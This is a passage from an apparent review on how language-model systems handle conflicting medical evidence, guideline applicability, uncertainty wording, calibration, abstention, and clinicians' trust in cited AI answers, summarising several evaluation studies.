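Pooling and counting both give wrong results when the same patients appear twice, as they do in the migraine review. Krishna and colleagues tested whether language models make this mistake. In one example, about the migraine-prevention drug erenumab, they gave the model a report of a trial called STRIVE, followed by either a later analysis of STRIVE or a report of a separate trial called ARISE.

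GPT-5.5 could recognise that two papers came from the same trial, but it did not use this when weighing them. When the researchers asked which paper came from a different trial, it was right all ten times for each of three drugs. When they asked it in separate requests to weigh the first report together with the later paper from the same trial, it counted the later paper as independent confirmation all five times for each drug.

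Telling the model to group papers by trial largely solved the problem. In two further examples, the error fell from four times in five to none, and GPT-5.5 still counted the independent trial as separate evidence. Results for smaller models were mixed. The test covers only a handful of drugs and repeats identical requests, so it cannot measure how often the mistake occurs in practice. But grouping papers this way takes little effort, especially if the provenance record includes each trial's registration number.

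### The same documents in a different order

Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, assembled 920 test items to study how models handle conflicting documents. Each item has a yes/no health question, a correct answer, and two web pages that take opposite sides. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, gave these items to six open-weight models with 4 billion to 14 billion parameters, under five conditions:

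| What the model received | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| No document | 82.4% |
| The correct page | 91.6% |
| The incorrect page | 42.5% |
| Both, with the correct page first | 82.5% |
| Both, with the incorrect page first | 71.4% |

Reading both pages did not help on average. With the correct page first, the models did about as well as with no document, and with the incorrect page first they did 11 points worse. Since 73.5% of the correct answers are "no", a program that always answered "no" would have beaten the models when the incorrect page came first.

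Reversing the order of the pages changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. All six models did better with the correct page first, although the difference for Qwen3.5-9B was small enough to be chance. A model could be very confident both before and after its answer changed. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B gave "yes" a probability of almost 100% with one order and almost 0% with the other.

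The pages in that example disagree less than their labels suggest. One says that exercise raises the protective kind of cholesterol and lowers triglycerides, another kind of fat in the blood. The other says that exercise does not directly lower cholesterol. Both could be largely right, because they describe different outcomes. A doctor would want an answer that separates these outcomes, which the yes/no format doesn't allow.

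The effect of source order varies between models and between studies. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 94.5% with the correct page first and 81.1% with it second, but two smaller models did better when it came second. The same study found almost no effect for the medical model Meditron3-8B, while Han and colleagues found a seven-point gap for that model. Differences in prompt format may explain this discrepancy. Developers therefore cannot fix the problem just by putting the best source first. They could run each question in both orders and treat a changed answer as a warning, though this doubles the number of model runs.

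These experiments also show that when a document contradicts a model's memory, always trusting either one is unsafe. The incorrect page turned 31.9% of Meditron3-8B's right answers into wrong ones, and 58.7% of those from Llama-3.1-8B, the general model it was built from. But of the questions each model had answered wrongly without a document, Meditron3-8B still got 38.3% wrong when given the correct page, and Llama-3.1-8B got 66.5% wrong.

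### A score for deciding when not to answer

Han and colleagues also tested a way to pick out the answers that a system should withhold. The obvious method is to withhold the answers in which the model has least confidence. This failed when the model had read only the incorrect page, because the most confident answers were slightly less accurate than the rest. They therefore trained a small program to predict, from the question, the documents and the model's probabilities, whether an answer was wrong despite a confidence above 70%. They combined this prediction with the model's confidence:

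*s* = (1 − α)*c* − α*r*

Here *c* is the model's confidence, *r* is the predicted chance that the answer is confidently wrong, and α sets how much each counts. Han and colleagues mainly used α = 0.5. With that value, an answer with a confidence of 0.9 and a risk of 0.8 scores 0.05, while one with a confidence of 0.7 and a risk of 0.1 scores 0.30. The system would give the second answer before the first, even though the model was less sure of it.

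A system that aimed to answer the best-scoring half of the questions was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than one that used confidence alone when both were given the two pages with the incorrect one first. When they were given only the incorrect page, the difference was 20.4 points.

These gains would probably be much smaller in a real product. Han and colleagues trained a separate program for each condition, but a working system has no label showing whether the page it has found is the incorrect one. When they trained the program on falls in confidence instead of on known mistakes, it was worse than confidence alone at spotting errors. The 920 items contain only 81 different questions, and the researchers do not mention keeping all the items on one question together when they divided the data into training and test sets. If those items were split between the sets, the program may partly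 have learned which questions each model gets wrong.

Another limit is that the documents are ordinary web pages, often informal, and the incorrect ones contradict settled evidence. Judging between two careful trials that disagree is harder, and often neither trial is wrong.

### Whether models reach the reviewers' conclusions

For the MedEvidence test, described in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) wrote 284 questions from the conclusions of 100 Cochrane reviews and gave 24 models the studies behind each conclusion. A typical question is whether closing a hole in the heart prevents more strokes than drugs do. The model must answer that the outcome is higher, lower or no different, that the effect is uncertain, or that there are too few data.

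The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers' conclusions 62.4% of the time. Its accuracy was 92% when every study, read alone, supported the review's conclusion, but only 41% when none did. Doctors most need a review when it reaches a conclusion that none of its studies reaches alone, for example when several small trials are inconclusive separately but show a benefit together, or when every trial reports a benefit but the reviewers judge all of them too flawed to believe.

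The contrast between 92% and 41% is partly circular, because Polzak and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 itself decide whether each study agreed with the review. The questions on which every study agreed were therefore ones that DeepSeek V3 could already answer from any single study. Other results support the same conclusion without this problem. Models generally did worse when the reviewers had rated the certainty of the evidence lower, and worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect". Asking the models to consider each study's design and grade its evidence did not remove the pattern.

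The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the models. Only 114 of the 329 articles were available in full, so the models often read just an abstract, while the reviewers could examine a trial's methods. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do considerably better.

In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) had seven models write conclusions instead of choosing them from a list. They gave the models the abstracts of the studies whose results were pooled in each of 81 meta-analyses. The best average score was 3.17 out of 5, even though the researchers had kept only meta-analyses whose conclusions a model judged could be inferred from the abstracts. Three language models graded the answers, and their scores agreed fairly well with those of annotators trained in pharmacy or biology.

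Ha and colleagues then reversed the factual claims in every abstract. The scores fell to about 1, because the models wrote coherent summaries of the false findings. Ha and colleagues treat this as a failure to reject bad evidence. However, the false abstracts agreed with one another, so a model could recognize them as false only from what it had learned in training. It would be fairer to expect a model to report what the abstracts claim and warn that this contradicts its training. The models that Mo and colleagues tested rarely gave such a warning.

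### Measuring whether an answer admits a conflict

An ordinary check of citations can miss a conflict completely. If one document supports a sentence and another contradicts it, the sentence passes because it has a supporting source. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose checking each claim against every document separately. A language model splits the answer into claims and labels each document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. One score is the share of claims that have documents on both sides. The other is the average, across claims, of this ratio:

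contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

Lower scores are better. For example, if one document supported the claim "vitamin D prevents falls" and another contradicted it, the ratio would be 0.5. Both documents would support the claim "vitamin D with calcium reduced falls, but a large yearly dose increased them", giving a ratio of 0, because a document counts as support if it backs any part of the claim. An answer therefore scores better if it describes the disagreement.

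The labelling found 90% of the conflicts in 2,293 examples from general sources and was right 93% of the time overall. Liu and colleagues then had three models use conflicting documents to write short reports on 100 topics. In GPT-5.4 Mini's reports, 51% of the claims were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and point out conflicts lowered this only to 50%, and with Qwen3-32B they raised it from 54% to 56%.

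These figures may make the reports look worse than they were. If a report states that one trial found fewer falls and, in the next sentence, that another found more, the method may treat each sentence as a separate one-sided claim, even though a doctor needs each finding attributed to its source. Liu and colleagues suggest that this treatment may be one reason the detailed instructions did not help more.

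Telling a model about a conflict in its sources can improve its answer. When Liu and colleagues showed four models these conflicts and asked them to answer again, accuracy rose by one to four percentage points on a set of general questions that often mislead people. But one model, which had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, switched to the wrong answer because several documents claimed otherwise. Relying on the number of documents favors the claims people repeat most, whether or not they are true.

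### Choosing a policy without creating false balance

A system that finds a real conflict can follow the stronger source, show both sides, combine the findings into one conclusion, or decline to make a recommendation. None of these works in every case. Following the stronger source works for the sleeping pill, but not when two equally careful guideline panels disagree. Showing both sides is honest, but a doctor who has only three minutes must then weigh the evidence as a reviewer would. Combining the findings works when chance or differences between patients explain the conflict, though MedEvidence suggests that models are weakest where the evidence is least certain. Declining makes sense when equally good sources disagree about something dangerous, but a system that declines too often is of little use.

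The system should apply the policies in order. It first removes duplicate reports and superseded editions, and separates findings by patient, dose and outcome. It then compares the quality of the evidence, and pools results only if they answer the same question. Finally, it shows the doctor any remaining conflict, with a recommendation if the evidence clearly favours one side. The main uncertainty is whether software can judge quality well enough for the middle step. Where it cannot, the system should show the doctor more of the conflict instead of trying to resolve it.

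In 2021, Kell and colleagues suggested that argumentation-based logic could help resolve conflicting evidence. In such a system, each recommendation is an argument that other arguments can attack, and it stands if all of those attacking arguments are defeated. A doctor could inspect every step of this reasoning. For example, one argument against the recommendation to use manipulation for cervicogenic headache is that the only placebo-controlled trial was not positive. Later evidence from comparisons with sham treatment defeats that argument, so the recommendation stands.

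But somebody first has to do the hard work of turning studies into arguments and deciding which attacks succeed. None of the methods tested by Han, Liu, Krishna and their colleagues uses this kind of logic. In current products, a model writes a summary of the evidence, which is the other route Kell and colleagues mentioned and called "more audacious". The logic could still help check whether a summary's recommendation follows from the findings it reports.

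Critics can object that showing conflicts creates false balance. One item in HealthContradict pairs a page stating that vaping may cause a serious lung disease with a page stating that vaping is not harmful at all. An answer that gave each page a paragraph would suggest that experts are evenly divided. ConflictScore could give such an answer a high score because it treats all documents equally, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Doctors who saw a dispute in every answer might also start to ignore real ones.

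This is a good argument against giving every source equal space, but not against showing conflicts. A system can leave out pages that fail a basic standard of evidence, then say which way the remaining sources lean and why. It should judge a dissenting source by its quality, not by how many others agree with it. A rule that hid minority views to avoid false balance would hide the one large trial of the sleeping pill, which is the best evidence available. The answer could begin with "The pill probably does not work. An earlier review found a benefit, but the patients in its trials knew what they were taking."

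## Guidance, applicability and uncertainty

A doctor who knows that a drug probably works still has to decide whether to prescribe it. For decisions about individual patients, *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) tells guideline panels to weigh benefits against harms and burdens, and to consider the certainty of the evidence and what patients value. Cost, feasibility, acceptability and fairness matter more when a panel advises a whole health system.

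Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues (2013) warn in the *GRADE Handbook* that many systematic reviews, perhaps most, leave out important outcomes, particularly harms. If an AI system bases the recommendation "prescribe the drug" on such a review, the reader will wrongly assume that somebody weighed the harms.

### Strong advice on weak evidence

Adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy for one type of inoperable lung cancer extends life by a few months on average. The certainty of that evidence is high, but chemotherapy also makes people ill, and some patients would rather go without it. Schünemann and colleagues therefore think a panel may recommend chemotherapy only weakly. They also expect a weak recommendation on whether to stay on the anticoagulant warfarin after a first unexplained blood clot in a deep vein. Good trials show that warfarin prevents further clots but causes bleeding, and patients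 differ on which they fear more.

The reverse happens with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. No randomised trial has compared giving antibiotics quickly with taking more time, so the certainty of the evidence is low. Panels would still very probably make a strong recommendation for giving them quickly, because the benefits clearly outweigh the drawbacks for most patients.

GRADE accepts strong recommendations on weak evidence in five situations. Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023), in *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, list them with examples:

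| Situation | Example | Strong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| A treatment may save lives in a deadly illness | Oseltamivir for avian flu, based on its effect in seasonal flu | Give it |
| Two treatments may work equally well, and one clearly does less harm | Clearing a bacterial infection, or radiotherapy, for an early lymphoma linked to the infection | Clear the infection |
| The benefit is doubtful and the harm is well established | Azathioprine with a steroid for scarring of the lungs | Do not give it |
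| Two treatments work equally well, and one may be more dangerous | Newer anticoagulants during pregnancy | Avoid the newer drugs |
| A treatment may do catastrophic harm | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer | Do not give it |

In all of these cases, according to MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved its recommendation wrong.

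Strong recommendations based on weak or no evidence are common. Chong and colleagues examined eight Irish national guidelines, half of them about emergencies, and found 151 strong recommendations. Of these, 78 rested on evidence of low or very low certainty and another 18 on no studies. Kell and colleagues propose that a system should withhold guidance, "if appropriate", when the evidence is weak or missing. A system that applied this criterion without the qualification would withhold almost two-thirds of the strong recommendations in these guidelines, including many for life-threatening emergencies.

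Panels also give strong advice on weak evidence for poorer reasons. Chong and colleagues could match 55 of the 78 recommendations to one of the five situations, but none of the guidelines gave the situation as its justification. Most of the other 23 dealt with local procedure, such as which organisation is responsible for a task. A panel's method also seems to matter. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* found that, in American heart guidelines, consensus panels made strong recommendations in 58% of cases where the evidence was low quality, compared with 38% for panels using evidence-based methods.

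An answering system should therefore report a strong recommendation together with the certainty of the evidence and the panel's reason. For sepsis, it could write, "Early treatment is strongly recommended despite low-certainty evidence, because delay may be fatal and the harms of early treatment are smaller." If the guideline gives no reason, the system should tell the doctor so.

### The same relative risk in different patients

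Suppose that a drug reduces the risk of stroke by a quarter, a relative risk of 0.75. What a patient gains depends on their baseline risk, meaning their chance of a stroke without the drug:

strokes prevented per 100 patients = 100 × baseline risk × (1 − relative risk)

| | Baseline risk of 20% | Baseline risk of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes per 100 patients without the drug | 20 | 2 |
| Strokes per 100 patients with the drug | 15 | 1.5 |
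| Strokes prevented per 100 patients | 5 | 0.5 |
| Patients treated to prevent one stroke | 20 | 200 |

Suppose the drug also causes serious bleeding in 1 patient in 100, whatever their risk of stroke. It then prevents five strokes for each serious bleed among the high-risk patients, but causes two serious bleeds for each stroke prevented among the low-risk patients. An answer that reports only "a 25% reduction in strokes" is faithful to the trial but gives both groups the same impression.

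Schünemann and colleagues make the same point about warfarin for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to strokes. The case for warfarin is much stronger in patients with a substantial risk of stroke than in those with minimal risk, so panels may need to make separate recommendations for the two groups.

The calculation assumes that the relative risk is the same at every baseline risk. Schünemann and colleagues think this is usually about right, but a drug can work better in some patients than in others. The baseline risk may be wrong if it comes from a trial, because trial patients are often healthier than the ones a doctor sees. A general question such as "Does this drug prevent strokes?" doesn't include a baseline risk. The system could ask for it, or show the benefit at two or three levels of risk and let the doctor choose the nearest.

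### Advice from somewhere else

In one of Kell and colleagues' examples, a doctor in Nottingham asks whether men on long-term GnRH analogues should have regular DEXA scans to measure bone density. GnRH analogues are hormone drugs for prostate cancer that can weaken the bones. The most relevant guideline the system finds comes from Wirral Community Teaching Hospital, in another region of England.

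The medical case for scanning men's bones also applies in Nottingham, but the number of scanners, the waiting time and the local funding may differ. Kell and colleagues want the system to flag uncertainty about whether the guideline applies. It could do this by giving the Wirral guideline's advice, naming the hospital, and adding that it found no policy for Nottingham. The doctor can then check on scanners with one phone call.

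Current models often fail to account for this problem because they lean towards American practice. *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 30 invented cases in which an American society and one from elsewhere disagreed about a scan, for example about whether to do it or which kind to use. When the question named no guideline, the American GPT-o3, the French Mistral Large and the Chinese DeepSeek R1 each followed the American advice in 27 cases. Asking in French made little difference.

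Choosing the American option is not an error if nobody has mentioned a country. It is more worrying that the models often failed to give the right advice for non-American guidelines even when the researchers told them which guideline to use. They were right in only 30% to 37% of these cases, compared with 77% to 87% for American guidelines. Web search raised the figure for non-American guidelines to between 50% and 80%, and attaching the full guideline raised it to between 80% and 90%.

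Newer models have a smaller version of the same problem. Bergamaschi and colleagues gave Gemini models a set of cases, and web search improved scores on those set outside the United States by only 4.2 percentage points. Supplying the right regional article roughly halved the American advantage, but the models still followed the international advice only 77.0% of the time. They did worse with the article for the wrong region than with no document.

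Stating the doctor's location does not reliably help either. In *Promise or Precaution*, clinicians began each query to OpenEvidence with their institution and country. The references were still overwhelmingly American, with none from the Global South, and the possible diagnoses for a child with fever in Kenya did not include malaria. The study is small and its searches date from mid-2025, but a doctor in Nairobi would consider the omission of malaria glaring. By contrast, the review *OpenEvidence* found that users could get answers better suited to Canada by specifying that they were not American. Perhaps the system can find Canadian guidance more easily than Kenyan.

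*Recent advancements in artificial intelligence applications for the mitigation of antimicrobial resistance* describes a test of six models against the national guidelines of Ireland, the UK, the United States and Norway. The models were 88% to 100% accurate in prescribing antibiotics but followed the guidelines less reliably on which drug to choose. Some also cited the guidelines wrongly, especially Norway's. Among the family doctors in the comparison, 58% to 92% of prescriptions followed national guidelines.

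Whether an answer applies also depends on which drugs are available. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026), a study involving Makerere University in Uganda, had models predict which epilepsy drugs local clinicians would prescribe. Neurologists who read the models' reasoning traced the errors to Western prescribing habits. The models worked from patients' notes rather than answering general questions, but the same habits could easily affect a general answer.

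None of these studies tested whether a system adapts to one hospital's resistance rates or to a drug shortage, which the urinary infection example would require. But giving a model the local document works much better than telling it where the doctor is, which suggests that a hospital could start by loading its own antibiotic policy and having the system search that first.

### What the uncertainty is about

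"The evidence is limited" can mean that nobody knows whether a treatment works, that it works but perhaps not for this patient, or that the system could not find much. The doctor needs to do something different in each case:

| What is uncertain | Example | What the doctor can do |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence | The trials of the invented headache drug recorded only four serious liver injuries | Discuss the unknown risk with the patient |
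| Its application to the patient | Nobody over 65 took part, and the patient is 80 | Consider the patient's liver, other drugs and likely benefit |
| The system's output | The system may have missed a sixth trial or misread a dose | Open the source or search again |

Uncertainty in the evidence and uncertainty in a system's answer vary independently. A system can be almost certain, correctly, that the evidence on a treatment is very weak. It can also be uncertain of its answer when the evidence is excellent, for example because it had access only to the abstract of the best trial. A doctor cannot tell from a single label such as "72% confident" whether the problem is the evidence or the system's answer.

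### Words for the certainty of evidence

GRADE's standard wording expresses uncertainty in the evidence by tying "probably" and "may" to levels of certainty. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues developed the current version through workshops and a survey of 110 people (*GRADE guidelines 26*, 2019). The writer starts with the level of certainty and then judges the size of the effect. That judgement should be based on absolute numbers. A relative risk of 0.84 for hip fractures means about 3 fewer fractures per 1,000 people if the baseline risk is 20 per 1,000, which most people would call a small effect. If the baseline risk is 200 per 1,000, the same relative risk means 32 fewer, which many would call moderate to large.

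Under this method, a writer would say that the headache drug "probably" increases the chance of at least halving headache days, because the certainty of the evidence is moderate. They would say that it "may slightly increase" the risk of serious liver injury, because the certainty is low and the trials found about 3 extra cases per 1,000 people.

The method also prevents the common mistake of describing an unclear result as "no effect". Santesso and colleagues give the example of a treatment that improves quality of life by 1.5 points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 4.2, when 1 point is enough to matter. Because the interval includes zero, a careless summary would report that the treatment does not work. If the evidence is of low certainty, the treatment should be described as one that "may increase" quality of life. If the estimate were only 0.3 points, the correct wording would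 be "may have little to no effect".

The word "may" is the weak point, because some survey respondents objected that readers could take it to mean "may or may not". Respondents liked the alternatives even less, and half rejected "appears". Most were specialists in review and guideline methods, and only 13% described themselves mainly as readers of reviews. The survey therefore shows that experts accept the wording, but it does not show that busy doctors understand "may" as low certainty. A system could help by printing the GRADE level beside the sentence.

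Software can apply the wording automatically. GRADEpro, a program for making evidence tables, already drafts an editable sentence based on the size of the effect and the certainty of the evidence. An answering system could do the same, using a fixed rule to choose between "may" and "probably" so that the language model could not strengthen the claim. Santesso and colleagues warn that automatic use can produce a monotonous list of statements, but this seems a minor drawback.

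### Whether a model's confidence means anything

Uncertainty in the system's own output needs a different measure. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers usually sort answers into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

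Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m* and *n* is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 95% confidence, of which 51 (85%) are right, and 40 answers with 70% confidence, of which 28 (70%) are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from 20 medical specialties. After each answer, they showed the model its response and asked it to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

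| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but only fifth in calibration, because it was overconfident. Calibration also varied by specialty, with an average error of 0.041 for skin disease and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. With only 100 questions per specialty, some of that difference may be due to chance.

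A model that was always 60% confident and right half the time would have an error of 0.10 without ever being very confident. An error of 0.10 therefore does not imply at least one confidently wrong recommendation in every ten, contrary to what Boie and colleagues write. Fewer than one in ten of GPT-5's answers were wrong at any level of confidence.

Good calibration can also be useless. If a system is right 80% of the time and attaches "80% confident" to every answer, its calibration is perfect, but a doctor can't tell which answers to doubt. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports almost exactly this for a model called Jais. Softening the model's probabilities by a fixed factor removed most of the calibration error, but the corrected confidence was nearly the same for almost every question. When a right answer and a wrong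 answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence only 58% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Other tests also suggest that a model's stated confidence is a poor warning of errors. In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, which used a Chinese nursing exam, Gemini 2.0 Pro reported high confidence on 30 of the 32 questions it got wrong. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found no significant correlation between confidence and accuracy for ChatGPT-5 or Gemini 2.5. These models are no longer the newest, and exam questions have a single right answer, whereas an answer from the literature may contain ten claims. One confidence score for the whole answer would reveal little about any single claim, even if the score were well calibrated.

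### When to give no answer

Abstention means declining to give guidance because the evidence is too weak or the system's confidence is too low. In Kell and colleagues' example of speech therapy after a brain injury, the system would report that there is no answer in the literature.

That explanation is a useful answer, because the doctor can stop searching and rely on judgement. But the system needs good grounds for it, such as a systematic review that searched four databases up to March 2026 and found no trials. An empty result from a quick search is weak evidence that no studies exist, because searches often miss relevant passages, as the tests by Kim and colleagues showed. The date of the evidence matters too. Kell and colleagues support their example with a publication from 2002, and a doctor in 2026 can't learn from it whether anyone has run a trial since.

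Models sometimes give definite answers that the evidence can't support, and sometimes report a lack of evidence when there is enough. In Wang and Chen's test on Cochrane reviews, 1,054 questions could not be answered for lack of evidence, and GPT-5 recognized this for only 37% of them. It gave a definite answer to most of the rest. But when GPT-5 did reply that there was too little evidence, it was right only 30% of the time. These rates imply that it wrongly reported a lack of evidence for about 900 of the 7,476 questions that the reviews had answered, or roughly 12%. Simply making the model more cautious would therefore not have solved the problem.

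*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that even very accurate models often fail to abstain on multiple-choice medical questions when they are uncertain. Adding an explicit option to abstain helped far more than altering the questions, while larger models and more elaborate prompts brought little improvement. Developers should therefore give models this option, but Wang and Chen's results show that it is not enough, since GPT-5 had it and often abstained on the wrong questions.

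Abstaining also has a cost, which an invented example makes clear. A system receives 1,000 questions. It is at least 90% confident on 500 of them and gets 475 right. On another 300 its confidence is between 70% and 90%, and it gets 240 right. On the last 200 its confidence is below 70%, and it gets 100 right. The developer can choose among three rules:

| Rule | Questions answered | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld |
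|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 185 | 0 |
| Answer if at least 70% confident | 800 | 85 | 100 |
| Answer if at least 90% confident | 500 | 25 | 340 |

Moving from the first rule to the 70% rule avoids 100 errors and loses 100 right answers, which is worthwhile if an error does more harm than a right answer does good. Moving to the 90% rule avoids another 60 errors but loses 240 more right answers, or four for each error, so it is worthwhile only if an error does more than four times as much harm as a right answer does good. In general, if a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right answer does good, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is above *k* / (*k* + 1). The threshold should therefore be higher for a question about a chemotherapy dose than for one about how long a cold usually lasts.

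All this depends on how well the system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If that confidence were uninformative, the system would lose about 4.4 right answers for each error avoided, wherever the developer set the threshold. The score that Han and colleagues tested combines confidence with a predicted risk of error to try to improve that separation.

The example also ignores that a doctor who gets no answer may end up worse off, by guessing or by spending the remaining two minutes on Google. A system can reduce this risk by withholding only the part of an answer it cannot support. For the speech therapy question, it could give no recommendation but still report which databases it searched and up to what date, list any studies of slurred speech from other causes, and suggest asking a speech therapist.

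## Whether clinicians check sources, and what citations do to trust

Dated citations, evidence grades and exact quotes protect patients only if they help a doctor tell good answers from bad ones. Trust is a doctor's willingness to act on an answer, and it is warranted when it depends on the answer's reliability, so that the doctor acts on right answers and rejects wrong ones.

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and doctors follow 60% of them whether they are right or wrong. The doctors act on 54 right answers and 6 wrong ones. If the developer then adds references and doctors follow 90% of both right and wrong answers, they act on 81 right answers and 9 wrong ones. A survey would show a large rise in trust, but the doctors are no better at spotting mistakes, and three more patients get bad advice. The change might be worthwhile if mistakes are mild, but not if they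 are dangerous or the system is often wrong. Features that build warranted trust would lead doctors to act on more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. An experiment can detect this only if some of the answers are wrong and the researchers report separately how doctors responded to those.

### What doctors prefer and what they follow

Doctors like precise sources. In a randomised study by Carl and colleagues (2026), *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution*, 30 urologists assessed two chatbots on ten cases of urological cancer. One was ChatGPT. The other, UroBot, puts references in the text and shows a preview of each source passage. It combines GPT-4o with a document search, according to *Application of Large Language Models in Chronic Disease Care*.

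The urologists rated 73% of UroBot's recommendations as correct, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. They found UroBot's sources verifiable 84% of the time, compared with 35% for ChatGPT, and they trusted UroBot more. ChatGPT's citations were often vague, and 28% were outdated or did not exist, while UroBot's matched the guideline down to the subsection and page.

This is good evidence of which chatbot the urologists preferred, but weak evidence about whether their trust was warranted. Both chatbots gave many wrong answers, and the abstract doesn't report trust ratings for those answers separately. The urologists may also have trusted UroBot because it was more accurate, not because of its references. The same urologists judged correctness, so tidy references may have made UroBot's recommendations look more correct than they were.

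*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news report from October 2026, describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They followed the advice at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed it came from. The report's summary doesn't give the number of doctors or indicate that any of the advice was wrong. Ignoring the source was sensible if all the advice was good, but if some of it was bad, the result would mean that doctors are about as likely to follow bad advice from an AI system as from a colleague.

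An earlier chest X-ray experiment, reported in *Would Your Doctor Take AI's Advice?*, did include wrong advice. Researchers gave 138 radiologists and 127 internal or emergency medicine doctors accurate or inaccurate advice, labelled as coming from AI or a human expert. The radiologists generally gave lower ratings to advice labelled as AI, but accurate advice improved both groups' diagnoses whatever the label, so doctors' opinions of advice are a poor guide to how they use it. With inaccurate advice, 27% of the radiologists and 41% of the other doctors gave a wrong diagnosis.

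### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative experiment on citations so far, reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and returns an answer with the passages it used. In the experiment, CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions (736 decisions in total). The researchers did not tell them in the invitation that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

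For each question, the doctor first answered alone. The doctor then saw CORA's answer and its passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and finally kept or changed their own answer.

Doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA, and only one doctor did worse with it. The study had no control group of doctors who reconsidered their answers without CORA, so some of the gain may have come from having a second chance to think.

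The decisions that matter for warranted trust are those in which either CORA or the doctor was right at first, but not both:

| Doctor's view of the passages | CORA right, doctor wrong: doctor switched to the right answer | CORA wrong, doctor right: doctor gave up the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

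A citation that seemed to support CORA made doctors much more willing to change their answers and, if anything, worse at telling when they should. When a doctor thought a passage supported CORA, right advice was 43 percentage points more likely to change the doctor's mind, and wrong advice was 57 points more likely. Right advice still changed minds more often than wrong advice, but the gap shrank from 26 points to 12.

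Doctors had good reason to take notice of the passages. On 192 questions that three doctors had rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of them found a supportive passage and 66% of the time when they did not. The problem was the few questions on which a passage seemed to support a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that such a passage can be about the right disease and drug but lack the fact that settles the question. They also argue that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer, but an outdated textbook plainly can.

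The column for wrong advice covers only 48 decisions, so the true rate could easily be 50% or 80% rather than 65%. The researchers also did not randomly assign supportive passages to answers. Doctors who were already persuaded by CORA's answer may have judged the passages more kindly, in which case the answer, not the passages, changed their minds.

In the experiment, doctors had to judge every passage before going on, and the relevant sentences were already highlighted. Few doctors in a clinic would check so thoroughly, yet even the doctors in the experiment often changed a right answer to a wrong one after reading the sources. The usual advice to "check the sources" may therefore give less protection than it seems to.

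### Automation bias

Researchers studied automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of one's own judgement or other available evidence, long before doctors had chatbots. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 American clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to help.

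A trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested the same weakness with a language model. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. They worked through six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. About 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the physicians had accurate suggestions throughout, while the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases for the other half.

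One of these cases described a woman with drooping eyelids, weakness that got worse during the day, and antibodies typical of the muscle disease myasthenia gravis. The altered suggestion was ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and it cited an electrical muscle test result that was not in the case. A physician could have caught the error by looking for that result.

Physicians given the flawed suggestions averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. If those averages cover all six cases and the gap arose only in the three altered ones, the gap in those three was about 23 points. The trial can't show how much the course helped, because everyone took it. It also didn't test physicians without advice, so some of the gap may come from the accurate suggestions raising scores.

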